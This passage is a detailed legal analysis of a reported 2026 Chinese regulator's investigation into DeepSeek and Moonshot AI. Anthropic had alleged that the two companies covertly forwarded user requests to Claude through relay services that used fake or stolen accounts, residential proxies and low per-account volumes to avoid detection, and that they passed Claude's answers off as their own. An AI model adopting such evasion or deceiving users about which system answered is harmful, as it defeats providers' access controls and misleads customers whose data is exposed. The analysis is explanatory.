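# Chinese data-export and personal-information rules in the 2026 investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

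## The allegations, the investigation and the laws involved

China restricts what data companies may send out of the country and what they may do with information about identifiable people. Most of these restrictions come from three statutes: the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, and the Data Security Law (DSL) and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), both of 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, writes many of the detailed rules under these laws and enforces a large part of them. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, published on 22 September 2026, reported that the CAC was investigating two of China's best-known AI companies, DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. The article relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter.

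The investigation stems from an allegation made on 10 September by Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic alleged that the two companies had passed some of their users' requests to its model, Claude, and had presented Claude's answers to those users as the work of their own models. This practice, called forwarding here, would look like deception of customers in any country. In China it may also be an unlawful export of data, since text that people typed into a Chinese service would have ended up with an American company. No authority has published findings and neither company has responded publicly, so every legal conclusion about the case is conditional.

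### What Anthropic alleges

The allegation appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes cases that the company's investigators dealt with between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the cases concern hacking, fraud, surveillance and other abuse of Claude. The last group concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). Developers routinely do this with models they own or have permission to use, because it costs less than building the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of covertly distilling Claude on an industrial scale.

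Distillation and forwarding are different acts, a distinction 三村 (2026) also makes in *中国がDeepSeek・Kimiのを調査か*, an article for a Japanese security news site. A company can distil Claude without touching any user's data, by writing its own questions and saving the answers. It can also forward a user's request to Claude and keep nothing. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek did both, by sending users' questions to Claude, returning its answers to the users, and collecting the exchanges as training material. The Chinese export rules apply to the forwarding, whether or not any training followed. Training on the saved exchanges is a further use of the same data and raises separate questions.

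Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. According to Anthropic, the companies therefore reached it through relay services, known in the trade as "transfer stations", which resell access to foreign AI models through accounts they control. Anthropic says these services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards. They also use stolen API keys, the credentials a program uses to identify itself to the model's owner. Some keep copies of the conversations that pass through and sell them. Different companies also share the same channels. Anthropic traced one pool of accounts to the technology group Alibaba and found that some of them had also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi. A request from a DeepSeek user may therefore have passed through at least one other party before it reached Claude.

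The Moonshot case is the better documented of the two. Over ten days, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 customer requests that Moonshot relayed to Claude, the vast majority of them to Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable model lines. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. An account's apparent location shows where its traffic exited, which may not be where the requests began. Each account averaged five or six requests a day, so no single account would stand out from an ordinary customer's.

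Anthropic's figures for Moonshot leave out two facts a regulator would want, the dates of the ten days and the number of people who sent the 300,000 requests. One person may send a single request or, when using a model to write software, hundreds in an afternoon, so the requests could have come from a few thousand customers or a great many more. The number of people matters because the choice of export procedure under Chinese law depends partly on how many people's information a company sends abroad.

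According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was more selective, picking out users who reached its models through outside coding tools, such as OpenCode or Anthropic's own Claude Code and Claude Agent SDK. Such a tool, called a "harness", runs on a developer's computer, reads and edits files there, and sends the model whatever material the task requires. The developer can often choose which company's model the tool uses. DeepSeek allegedly checked incoming requests for strings of text that identified the tool, tagged the users it recognised, and relayed requests from some of them to Claude Opus.

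If this is right, somebody at DeepSeek must have written the check, so an accident or a misconfigured server is an unlikely explanation. The people affected would have been developers at work rather than the general public using DeepSeek's app, and developers tend to send source code, internal documents and passwords through such tools. But the check would have run on DeepSeek's own machines, which Anthropic cannot see, and Anthropic does not explain how it learned of the check. The tags may have been included in the forwarded requests. Anthropic also does not say how many requests DeepSeek forwarded or how many accounts carried them.

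Anthropic observed over 23 million exchanges that it attributes to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and over 12.1 million that it attributes to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. These totals cover each distillation campaign as a whole, including traffic whose only purpose was to harvest training material, so they are not counts of user requests sent abroad. Anthropic does not break them down. Spread evenly over the three months, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges come to about 250,000 a day. The forwarded requests in the ten-day period come to about 30,000 a day, roughly an eighth as many, but this fraction is only a rough guide because it is unknown whether those ten days were typical. No such estimate is possible for DeepSeek, whose traffic ran at about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average. The share of that traffic that came from users could be large or tiny.

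The other five companies matter here mainly as a contrast to DeepSeek and Moonshot. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, puts the combined volume of all the campaigns at roughly 190 million exchanges and describes all seven companies as relaying customer requests through Claude. Anthropic's own wording is narrower. The company attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba but does not describe Alibaba forwarding its users' requests. It accuses Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, of using Claude to clean up training data. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax allegedly ran its own relay service behind a shell company. That service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so its customers presumably knew they were using a foreign one.

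Xiaomi's case is the closest to those of the two companies under investigation. Xiaomi allegedly saved whole conversations between users and its own MiMo models, then ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to its users. In a more general passage, Anthropic writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot also fed conversations between users and their own models into Claude. These two companies may therefore have sent Claude two kinds of user data: live requests, to get an answer for the user, and conversations in which the user already had an answer. Sending the conversations would be harder to defend, because it did nothing for the user. Anthropic gives no separate figures for these conversations at either company.

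Some of the people concerned were outside China. Anthropic mentions names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages, many of whom came through routing services (websites that offer many companies' models through one connection) popular in the United States and Europe. It first says this about DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot together, then gives almost the same description for Xiaomi alone, which suggests that most of the evidence comes from Xiaomi. The few individual examples for DeepSeek and Moonshot are mostly Chinese. They include surveillance footage that a user with probable links to the Chinese military gave to Kimi, and police software that engineers worked on with DeepSeek. One DeepSeek example involves data from a Russian defence agency.

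Anthropic is less consistent than the headlines that followed about whether users knew their requests were being forwarded. It says both companies forwarded requests "silently" and, more generally, that labs rerouted requests without their users' knowledge or permission. But it also acknowledges that it does not know whether Moonshot had notified its customers, and in the DeepSeek case it mostly qualifies the claim with "likely". Although Anthropic could see requests arrive, it could not see what customers had read and accepted when signing up.

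Anthropic is well placed to know how many requests reached its servers, which accounts sent them and what they contained, but less well placed to know who was behind the accounts. It attributes the campaigns to particular companies "with high confidence", but does not set out the evidence for each attribution in a form that an outsider could check. It is also an interested party, since it competes with the companies it accuses.

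But one part of the allegation hardly depends on trusting Anthropic's motives. If its descriptions of a surveillance archive from Chengdu and the internal code of a Chinese state-owned enterprise are accurate, investigators at this American company must have read the material, however it reached them. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but does not disclose whether it did so in these two cases.

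### The reported investigation

All public information about the CAC's investigation traces back to one story in The Information, by Jing Yang and Qianer Liu. Their sources said the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot after Anthropic alleged that both had been routing sensitive user data to Claude. In a public post that Stan quotes, Yang added that the CAC summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report, then "quickly zeroed in" on these two because of the examples the report gave.

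Articles that retell the story add further details. Stan writes that regulators had questioned staff at both companies, that the investigation was still open and that the CAC had not decided on any penalty. Neither company had commented publicly, and Stan notes that The Next Web had not independently verified the report. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 (2026), the Chinese-language service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports in *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* that CAC officials visited the offices of both companies and interviewed executives and employees to judge how serious the leak was. 三村 describes the same visits and interviews. Rahmoune (2026), in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête*, for the French technology site Clubic, mentions that other Chinese AI companies had started their own audits. None of these articles cites a second source inside the companies or the regulator, so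 their agreement does little to confirm the original report.

The retellings can also mislead in small ways. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 calls the interviews with executives *yuetan*, which in Chinese administrative law means a regulator's summons to a talk, a recognised measure short of a formal penalty. But the word is the news agency's rendering of Western press reports, not the CAC's own term, so it isn't evidence of which procedure the regulator was following.

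According to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, the Chinese government is worried that military, police and company data may have become visible to the American side through an American company's system, in breach of Chinese data security rules. The choice of companies fits this account. As Stan points out, Alibaba is not the focus, although its campaign was more than six times as large as Moonshot's. A regulator that cared chiefly about distillation would presumably have started with Alibaba. Concern for users' data in general does not quite explain the choice either, because Xiaomi allegedly sent users' conversations to Claude as well. But the examples given for DeepSeek and Moonshot involve the Chinese state and its enterprises, whereas Anthropic links Xiaomi's traffic largely to routing services with Western customers. All this is inference from a single remark by a reporter and from the pattern of the allegations,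 as the CAC has given no reasons.

It has given no public sign of the investigation. By 24 September, 三村 had looked for an official notice and found none, nor any public document confirming that state secrets had leaked or that either company had broken Chinese law. By early December 2026, no outcome had come to light, nor had any statement about the investigation from DeepSeek or Moonshot. The silence could mean that the inquiry is still under way, that it ended quietly, or that it was smaller than the reports suggested.

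Two Chinese ministries rejected claims of distillation in the same weeks, but they spoke before Anthropic published its allegations about forwarding and were not responding to them. On 8 September American law enforcement and intelligence agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of large-scale distillation, and the Foreign Ministry in Beijing rejected the charge the next day. The Commerce Ministry had already denied that Moonshot distilled American models to build its Kimi K3. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of that statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The denials concern how Chinese companies train their models and do not address what happened to users' data.

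The CAC has unusually wide powers for a regulator. It supervises data exports, coordinates the protection of personal information, and runs the registration that a company needs before it offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public. Stan notes that it can order products withdrawn and can act without going to court. It is also, under a second name, the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, which gives it more standing among the ministries than an ordinary agency would have. DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore need approval for their domestic business from the same agency that is asking about their data exports.

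### The rules and their rank

Chinese legislation comes in ranks. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council, the central government, issues administrative regulations to implement them. Ministries and bodies such as the CAC issue departmental rules on particular matters, usually titled "measures" or "provisions". A lower rule may not contradict a higher one, and in practice most lower rules fill gaps that the laws leave on purpose. For instance, the PIPL lists the ways a company may send personal information abroad but leaves the thresholds and paperwork to the CAC.

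Six sets of rules bear on the case. The table gives them in order of rank.

| Rules | In force | What they govern | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | June 2017; amended version since 1 January 2026 | The security of networks and the duties of those who operate them | The CAC as coordinator, with the industry ministry and the police |
| Data Security Law (DSL) | September 2021 | Data of all kinds, graded by importance to the state and the public | Regulators of each industry, the police and the state security organs; the CAC coordinates for online data |
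| Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) | November 2021 | The handling of information about identifiable people, including its transfer abroad | The CAC as coordinator, with other ministries and local governments |
| Network Data Security Management Regulations (State Council) | January 2025 | Detailed duties under the three laws for electronic data on networks | The CAC as coordinator, with the police, the state security organs and industry regulators |
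| The CAC's data-export measures | In stages, September 2022 to January 2026 | The procedures for sending data abroad, and the exemptions from them | The CAC and its provincial offices; the market regulator shares responsibility for certification |
| Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | August 2023 | Services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China | The CAC and the other ministries with duties in the field |

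A single forwarded request may fall under all three laws. If a developer pastes a customer database into a coding tool, the names and telephone numbers in it are personal information, so the PIPL applies. The database as a whole is data, so the DSL also applies, and more strictly if the authorities class the contents as important. The company that runs the AI service is a network operator with duties under the Cybersecurity Law. A regulator can apply more than one of these laws to the same act, but it cannot fine a company twice for that act.

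The fifth row of the table covers several documents on data export. The CAC uses this term for providing data that a company collected or generated in China to a recipient abroad, including by giving the recipient remote access to data stored on a Chinese server. The measures set out three procedures. The strictest is a security assessment, in which the CAC itself reviews the export in advance. Under a standard contract, the exporter and the foreign recipient sign a text written by the CAC, and the exporter files it with the regulator. Under certification, an accredited body approves a company's exports. Provisions of March 2024 relaxed the system by exempting many small or routine transfers from all three procedures.

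The most recent changes were the amended Cybersecurity Law and the CAC's measures on certification, which both took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment raised penalties and added an article on AI. That article is mostly a statement of policy that the state will support research and computing infrastructure and improve ethical rules and risk monitoring. Anthropic says it detected the seven companies' campaigns in the months after February 2026, and its totals for DeepSeek and Moonshot cover activity between May and July. Every set of rules in the table was already in force in its present form by then, so neither company could argue that its conduct predated them.

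Authorities other than the CAC may also have an interest in the case. The DSL leaves data containing state secrets to separate secrecy legislation, and the protection of military data to rules set by the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. If Anthropic is right about the surveillance footage in its Moonshot example, part of the case could pass to bodies that publish even less than the CAC does.

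## Did data leave China, and who was responsible for sending it?

Forwarding a user's request to Claude seems to be a data export in the ordinary sense. According to Anthropic, at least one relay service acted as an intermediary, some users were outside China, and some worked for businesses that may have had their own contracts with DeepSeek or Moonshot. These details affect which requests count as exports and which company is responsible for them.

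### What counts as an export

The CAC's working definition comes from its guide to applying for a security assessment, whose third edition dates from 27 June 2025. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, this edition simplified the forms and the procedure but left the content of the 2024 edition essentially unchanged. Under the guide, data export takes place in any of three situations:

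- A company transmits data that it collected or generated in its operations in China to a place abroad.
- The data stays on a server in China, but an organisation or person abroad can query, retrieve, download or export it.
- Somebody outside China handles the personal information of people in China, in circumstances that bring the activity under the PIPL.

The guide is an administrative document, not a law, but other Chinese authorities use the same definition. The Ministry of Transport's draft guide for the car industry, *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025 版）（征求意见稿）* (2025), applies the same three categories to data from vehicles.

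The CAC added the last category later. In its July 2022 answers to reporters, it listed only transmission or storage abroad and access from abroad. 段志超 and colleagues (2022) pointed out at the time, in *国家网信办正式发布《数据出境安全评估办法》*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, that this left unclear whether a foreign company that collected data directly from people in China needed an assessment. The present wording treats such collection as an export, so an AI company could not avoid the rules by having its users in China connect directly to a server in Singapore and forwarding their requests from there.

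European law treats direct collection differently. Christakis explains in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that Europeans who use DeepSeek's chatbot send their data directly to servers in China, with no European company in between. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, this is not a "transfer", so the EU's special rules on transfers do not apply, although the rest of its data protection law does. A lawyer who applied the European concept in China would therefore define exports too narrowly.

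Whether a transfer counts as an export depends on where the data goes, not on the recipient's nationality. Zhou, in *China's Cross-Border Data Transfer*, reports the CAC's October 2025 explanation that "overseas" refers to the place where the access occurs. A Chinese citizen who runs a relay service from Osaka is therefore a recipient abroad, and so is one in Hong Kong, which the export rules treat as outside the border. The definition doesn't require the recipient to keep the data or a person to read it, so it covers a model abroad that processes a request for a few seconds.

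The definition is broad, but most kinds of data may leave China freely. Arnold & Porter's *China clarifies cross border data transfer rules* (2025) summarises CAC guidance stating that the export system mainly regulates personal information and important data (data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety). For example, a forwarded question about the boiling point of ethanol would count as an export but would need no procedure.

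### Following a request abroad

Suppose a customer in Chengdu sends a question to Kimi. The question first goes to a Moonshot server, presumably in China, so Moonshot has not yet exported any data. Moonshot then passes it to a relay service. If the relay's server is in Singapore or Japan, where most of the accounts in the Moonshot case appeared to be, this transfer takes the data out of China, and the relay's operator is the foreign recipient. When the relay submits the question to Claude, Anthropic becomes a second foreign recipient.

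The recipients are the people who control the relay account and the company whose machines take in the data. The account is only a set of credentials. If a relay uses a stolen API key, the account is in the name of a victim, who may be billed but has no part in the export.

A relay may also receive requests inside China, for instance through a server in Shenzhen that forwards them from Chinese customers to accounts abroad. Moonshot would then have handed the data to another party within the country, and could argue that the relay exported it. That argument is weak if Moonshot chose the relay to reach Claude, because the PIPL places most of its duties on the "handler", the party that decides why and how to process personal information. A company that chooses an American model to answer its customers has made that decision. If the relay kept copies to sell, it became a handler too, because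 it was processing the data for its own purpose, but Moonshot would still be responsible. The statutes do not mention relay services, so this conclusion is an inference from their general definitions.

Using an intermediary does not reduce the exporter's duties. Article 39 of the PIPL requires a handler to tell individuals the foreign recipient's name and contact details, and Article 38 requires it to take the measures needed to ensure that the recipient protects the information to the law's standard. One edition of the CAC's self-assessment template also requires the exporter to describe its data centres, the links over which the data travels and any later transfer to other recipients after the data has left China. To apply truthfully, the exporter would have had to mention Anthropic. It would also have had to assess the obligations that the foreign recipient had undertaken. DeepSeek and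 Moonshot could hardly have obtained undertakings from a company that refuses to serve customers in China, or reliable ones from a relay that operated under false identities.

The export rules still apply to data sent through a relay if the text of the request identifies somebody, although the relay partly hides the user from Anthropic, which sees a fictitious customer in Singapore instead of the real one in Chengdu. Removing the names may not be enough to avoid the rules, because they also cover personal information that has only been de-identified, as 段志超 and colleagues note.

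Coding tools send files from the developer's computer to the model, so the data leaving China may include much more than what the user typed. If Claude was answering in place of DeepSeek's model, its replies would have helped determine which files went abroad next. DeepSeek would still be the sender, because the files passed through its servers and it chose where to forward them.

The saved conversations that both companies allegedly fed into Claude are a simpler case. If a company took them from its own storage in China and sent them abroad to produce training data, that company alone started the export.

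### Users in China and users abroad

Under Article 3, the PIPL applies to anyone's personal information, including a foreigner's, if the handling takes place in China. The usual English version of the article is easy to misread. Creemers and Webster (2021), in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*, translate its first sentence as covering the handling of "the personal information of natural persons within the borders" of the country, which could mean that the law protects only people who are in China. In the Chinese text, "within the borders" modifies "handling".

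The article's second paragraph extends the law to some handling outside China of information about people inside the country. The law applies if the purpose is to provide them with products or services, if the handler analyses or assesses their activities, or in other cases that laws or administrative regulations specify.

For a user in China, both the PIPL and the definition of export clearly apply. The company handles the user's information in China, or handles it abroad to provide them with a service, and forwarding sends the information to a foreign recipient. A breach of the export rules is easiest to establish in this case.

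The PIPL may also cover a developer in Berlin who sends a request to DeepSeek. In the version of its privacy policy dated 22 December 2025, which Christakis quotes, DeepSeek tells users worldwide that it directly collects, processes and stores their personal data in China. Once the request reaches China, the PIPL governs DeepSeek's handling of any personal information in it. When DeepSeek forwards the request, that information leaves China, although the CAC exempts some data of this kind from its export procedures.

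If the developer's request never enters China, forwarding it does not export data from China. DeepSeek publishes its models under a licence that lets others run them on their own machines, so a user of a copy hosted in Frankfurt sends DeepSeek nothing that it could forward. Moonshot would also export nothing from China if it served foreign customers entirely from Singapore and forwarded their requests from there, although it would still be deceiving those customers. Chinese law could still apply if Moonshot's staff in Beijing opened the records, because that would be handling in China, or if the requests were used to analyse the activities of people in China.

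A routing service may send a request for a DeepSeek model to DeepSeek itself or to another company that hosts a copy. DeepSeek could have inspected and forwarded only the requests that reached machines it controlled, so counting everyone who selected a DeepSeek model on such a service would overstate the number of users affected.

The PIPL may also apply directly to some of the recipients. A relay service abroad that offers access to individual customers in China falls within the second paragraph of Article 3 and would have to appoint a representative in China under Article 53. It is less clear whether the law applies to Anthropic. The company bars users in China, so it does not intend to serve them, but Claude allegedly analysed surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu for abnormal behaviour, which comes close to assessing the activities of somebody inside the country. Anthropic would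 answer that the user chose the purpose and that it had not agreed to provide the service. The CAC could dispute this, though it has little practical power over a company that does not do business in China.

### Foreign data that only passes through China

Under a strict reading of the export rules, companies in China that process data for foreign clients would need permission to send the clients' own data back. Article 4 of the CAC's March 2024 provisions addresses this by exempting a company from all three export procedures when it brings personal information into China from abroad, processes it there and provides it to a party abroad (English text in Hao (2024), *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*). The exemption applies only if the personal information was collected and generated abroad and the processing adds no personal information or important data from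 China.

The article does not require the data to return to the country or client it came from. Read literally, it could cover data that arrives from Germany and leaves for the United States. The exemption also implies that the CAC regards such a transfer as an export, since otherwise it would not need an exemption.

It is harder to say where an online service collects its data. If a user in Germany types a name into a website whose server is in Hangzhou, the company could be said to collect the name in Germany, where the user is, or in China, where the company receives it. The user's location seems the better test, because otherwise a foreigner's data would qualify for the exemption if it passed through a foreign subsidiary first but not if it came directly from the foreigner. But Article 4 leaves the point open, and a regulator that wanted to deny DeepSeek the exemption could quote the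 company's own policy, which says that it directly collects data in China.

Anthropic alleges in its report that DeepSeek forwarded requests from an IT operator who was working with data from a government agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence, and that the requests exposed live credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic does not say where the operator was. If the operator was in Russia and the requests went to a server in China, any personal information in them probably counts as collected abroad. DeepSeek would then have handled it in China, even if it only checked and forwarded the requests, because Article 4 of the PIPL defines handling to include transmission.

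Whether DeepSeek added Chinese data depends on how it sent the requests. A request forwarded by itself would probably meet the condition, because a tag identifying the operator's coding tool would contain no personal information about anyone in China. If DeepSeek instead combined the operator's saved conversations with those of Chinese users before sending them to Claude, it could not rely on the exemption for the Chinese users' conversations and might lose it for the whole batch. Requests that only passed through the same relay account are different, because their contents were not combined.

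Some of the material would not need the exemption. A password for a foreign database is not personal information unless it relates to an identifiable person, and it is unlikely to be "important data" under Chinese rules. So although the operator's requests may be embarrassing for relations with Moscow, they are a poor basis for charging DeepSeek with skipping an export procedure.

Article 10 of the same provisions still requires an exempt company that sends personal information abroad to meet its statutory duties to notify people, obtain their consent and assess the impact on them. Article 11 also requires it to keep the exported data secure. DeepSeek may therefore have broken the law by forwarding the Russian operator's personal information in secret, even if it did not need the CAC's approval.

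### Handler or entrusted party

Article 73 of the PIPL defines a handler as an organisation or individual that decides for itself the purposes and methods of handling personal information. DeepSeek fits this definition for its consumer app because it decides what data to collect and how to use it. Christakis likewise calls the Chinese company the sole "controller" of the chatbot's data, using the European term.

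The roles can change when a business buys access through an API. If a hospital builds an appointment assistant on DeepSeek's model, the hospital is the handler because it decides whose information to use and why. DeepSeek is an entrusted party (a "processor" in European law) because it computes the answers on the hospital's behalf. DeepSeek would still be the handler of the hospital's account and billing contacts, since it decides how to use those.

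Under Article 21, the handler and the entrusted party must agree on the purpose, duration and method of the work, the kinds of information involved and the measures to protect it. The handler must supervise the entrusted party, which may not go beyond the agreed purpose or method. The entrusted party needs the handler's consent to pass the work to anyone else, and must return or delete the information if the contract is void or ends.

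Secret forwarding would probably break the first two of these restrictions. The hospital paid for an answer from DeepSeek's model and never approved a relay service or an American competitor as subcontractors. Keeping the exchanges to train a new model would serve DeepSeek's purpose and not the hospital's. DeepSeek might point to a clause in its terms that allows it to use outside suppliers. Such a clause could reasonably cover a company that rents servers to DeepSeek, but it would be hard to apply to a relay that reached Claude through stolen credentials.

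An entrusted party that departs from its instructions in this way may become a handler itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has an express rule on this. The PIPL does not, but its definition of a handler supports a similar conclusion. If DeepSeek decided by itself to send the hospital's data to Claude, it chose a method, and if it kept the results for training, it also chose a purpose. It would then have a handler's duties under the law when sending information abroad.

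DeepSeek would have to answer to the regulator in either role, because Article 66 penalises unlawful handling of personal information and is not limited to handlers. The roles matter more for the hospital, which would have little to explain if DeepSeek was the handler from the start. If the hospital was the handler, the CAC could ask whether it assessed the risks before entrusting the information to DeepSeek, as Article 55 requires, and whether it supervised the work. The hospital would have a good defence if it had a proper contract and could not have discovered the forwarding, but it would still have to show the contract.

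In several of Anthropic's examples, the handler is hard to identify because people were using the AI for their jobs. An engineer used Kimi to build an internal system for a state-owned enterprise, and an employee of a technology company gave DeepSeek internal documents to analyse. If their employers had arranged the accounts, the employers were probably the handlers of any personal information in the material. An employee who signed up independently, perhaps against company policy, could not normally have made an entrustment agreement on the employer's behalf. The AI company would then look more like a handler, and the employer would also have a problem with its own staff.

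All of this applies only to personal information. Source code that identifies nobody falls outside Article 21, so a business objecting to the code's export would have to rely on its contract, trade secret law or the rules for important data.

### The evidence that would decide these points

Most of the evidence is in the hands of DeepSeek, Moonshot and their suppliers.

| Evidence | What it would show | Who is likely to hold it |
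|---|---|---|
| Locations of the servers that received and forwarded requests | Whether the data was ever in China, and so whether sending it abroad was an export | The AI company and its cloud providers |
| Logs of outgoing traffic, with times and destinations | Where the data crossed the border, and whether the relay had an entrance in China | The AI company, the relay and telecom carriers |
| The forwarding code and the record of changes to it | Who decided to forward requests, from which users and since when | The AI company |
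| Contracts with the relay, invoices and payments | Who the direct recipient was, and whether the AI company knew where the data was going | The AI company and the relay |
| Users' locations and the routes by which their requests arrived | Which users were in China, and which foreign data might qualify for the exemption | The AI company and routing services |
| API terms and agreements with business customers | Who was the handler, and whether the customer allowed subcontracting | The AI company and its customers |
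| Impact assessments | Whether the AI company considered the risks before it sent the data | The AI company |
| Records of the requests that reached Claude | What arrived, when, and through which accounts | Anthropic |

The server locations and the outgoing logs are the most important evidence of whether data left China. Anthropic's records show only where a request came out of the relay network, and relay operators can disguise even that. One pool of accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba used residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary households' internet connections. The CAC could trace a request's whole route if it could match the time and text in Moonshot's logs with those in Anthropic's, but it cannot compel Anthropic to hand over its records.

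A log that shows user requests leaving a server in China for a relay abroad would establish the export by itself, and the forwarding code would show that somebody intended it. A missing impact assessment can also be evidence. Article 55 of the PIPL requires a handler to carry out an assessment before it sends personal information abroad, and Article 56 requires it to keep the report for at least three years, so a company that cannot produce one has either lost it or never made it. The Cybersecurity Law requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, so logs from May 2026 could lawfully have been deleted by December unless the CAC secured them when its officials reportedly visited the two companies in September.

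## Sorting the forwarded data by legal category

Chinese law lets most data leave the country, so an investigator who has shown that data was exported still has to find out what the requests contained. Anthropic's report gives four Chinese examples, two from Moonshot and two from DeepSeek. Anthropic describes each in a few sentences and has not published the requests, so each example could fall into different legal categories depending on facts that outsiders do not have.

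### The five categories

Under the PIPL, recorded information about an identifiable person is personal information unless it has been anonymised so that nobody can trace it back to that person. Article 28 adds stricter rules for sensitive personal information, which could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property if leaked or misused. This includes biometric features, religious beliefs, specific identities, health, financial accounts and movements, as well as all personal information about children under 14, but the list is not exhaustive. GB/T 45574-2025, a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out how companies should handle sensitive personal information.

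The DSL grades data by the harm a leak could do to the country. Article 21 (*Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China*, DigiChina's English translation, 2021) orders the authorities to draw up catalogues of important data but does not define the term. It defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests.

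Companies look to a national standard, *GB/T 43697-2024* (2024), in force since October 2024, for a definition of important data. In the English wording given in Huld's *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data*, important data concerns particular fields, groups or regions, or reaches a certain precision and scale, and its leak, alteration or destruction could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety. Data that affects only one organisation or individual citizens is generally not important data. The standard is a recommendation, but it is more specific than the statutes.

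A company grades a file by what a leak could harm and how badly. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls, translated the grading grid from China's recommended national standard on data classification in *中国の推奨性国家標準《データ安全技術―データの分類と等級区分の規則》と重要データ識別ガイドラインについて* (2024).

| What a leak would harm | Particularly serious harm | Serious harm | Ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|---|
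| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| The economy | Core | Important | General |
| Social order | Core | Important | General |
| The public interest | Core | Important | General |
| The rights of an organisation or individual | General | General | General |

If a leak could do several kinds of harm, the highest applicable grade applies to the data. Data is therefore graded at least "important" if a leak could directly harm national security, but stays in the general grade if a leak could harm only the company itself, however large its losses.

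Article 2 of the State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that an authority has classified by the legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. A document can therefore be damaging without being a state secret. If investigators are unsure, the national or a provincial secrecy bureau decides whether the material is secret and at what level. *GB/T 43697-2024* does not cover state secrets or military data, so the grid above does not apply to them.

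Personal information can also be important data. For example, patient files that each matter mainly to one person may matter to the state when they are collected across a whole province. 刘金瑞, a researcher at the China Law Society, argues in *数据跨境双轨制下个人信息出境监管豁免制度的适用与完善* (2024) that the exemptions for exporting personal information lift only the checks that protect individuals. On this view, a company could not use the exemptions to export a collection that also counted as important data.

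### Who decides that data is important?

An appendix to the standard lists 18 factors that indicate important data. In CISTEC's translation, data that matches one factor qualifies if it also meets the harm test. Several factors could fit Anthropic's examples: the security arrangements of key sites, source code that bears on China's technological strength, the configuration of critical information infrastructure (the networks that essential services depend on), and the trade secrets of key companies. The factors are worded so broadly that careful lawyers could grade the same file differently.

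Article 2 of the CAC's March 2024 provisions reduces this uncertainty for exporters. Companies must identify and declare important data under the relevant rules, but they need not submit data for a security assessment as important data unless the authorities have told them it is important or publicly designated it as such.

Huld takes this to mean that data counts as important only if a regulator has explicitly identified it. Livingston and Nunlist, in *Navigating China's new guidelines for exporting 'important data'*, call it a mistake to wait for notice. On their reading of Article 2, a company first works out with its industry regulator which of its data is important, then applies to the CAC to export that data. An official in Tianjin's free-trade zone told companies much the same, citing Article 2's first sentence. Jiangsu province's rules for its own free-trade zone, *中国（江苏）自由贸易试验区数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*,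 also require companies to identify and declare important data.

The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, which outrank the CAC's provisions, support the stricter reading. Article 37 of the regulations describes the exempt company as one that has identified and declared important data under the rules but has received no notice and found no publication covering the data in question. A company that never tried to identify important data would probably not fit that description. Still, Livingston and Nunlist think the CAC wrote Article 2 partly to free companies from the threat of penalties while they are still sorting their data. DeepSeek and Moonshot could use that argument if they had begun sorting theirs.

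Article 2 also leaves open who must have received the notice. Suppose a regulator has told a power company, but not Moonshot, that the company's network diagrams are important data, and one of its engineers pastes a diagram into Kimi. Moonshot would argue that it cannot act on a notice it never saw. The CAC could reply that important data keeps its status when it passes to another company. That reading would protect the state better but make the exemption unreliable for any business that stores other people's files.

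Public lists only partly solve the problem. DLA Piper's *China's free trade zone negative lists* (2026) found in July 2026 that most industry standards still lacked item-by-item criteria, and that the free-trade zones' export lists were the clearest guide available. These lists formally apply only to companies registered in the zones, though they may show how national regulators think. A 2025 list on the website of the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) is less helpful, because it describes important data in the credit-reporting business only as whatever the industry's regulators have notified or published.

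### Camera footage from Chengdu

Anthropic says that a Kimi user, probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), loaded data from a surveillance archive about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The archive included video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Some of the cameras were outside PLA facilities, a major state-owned enterprise, and institutes linked to the China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence and electronics company.

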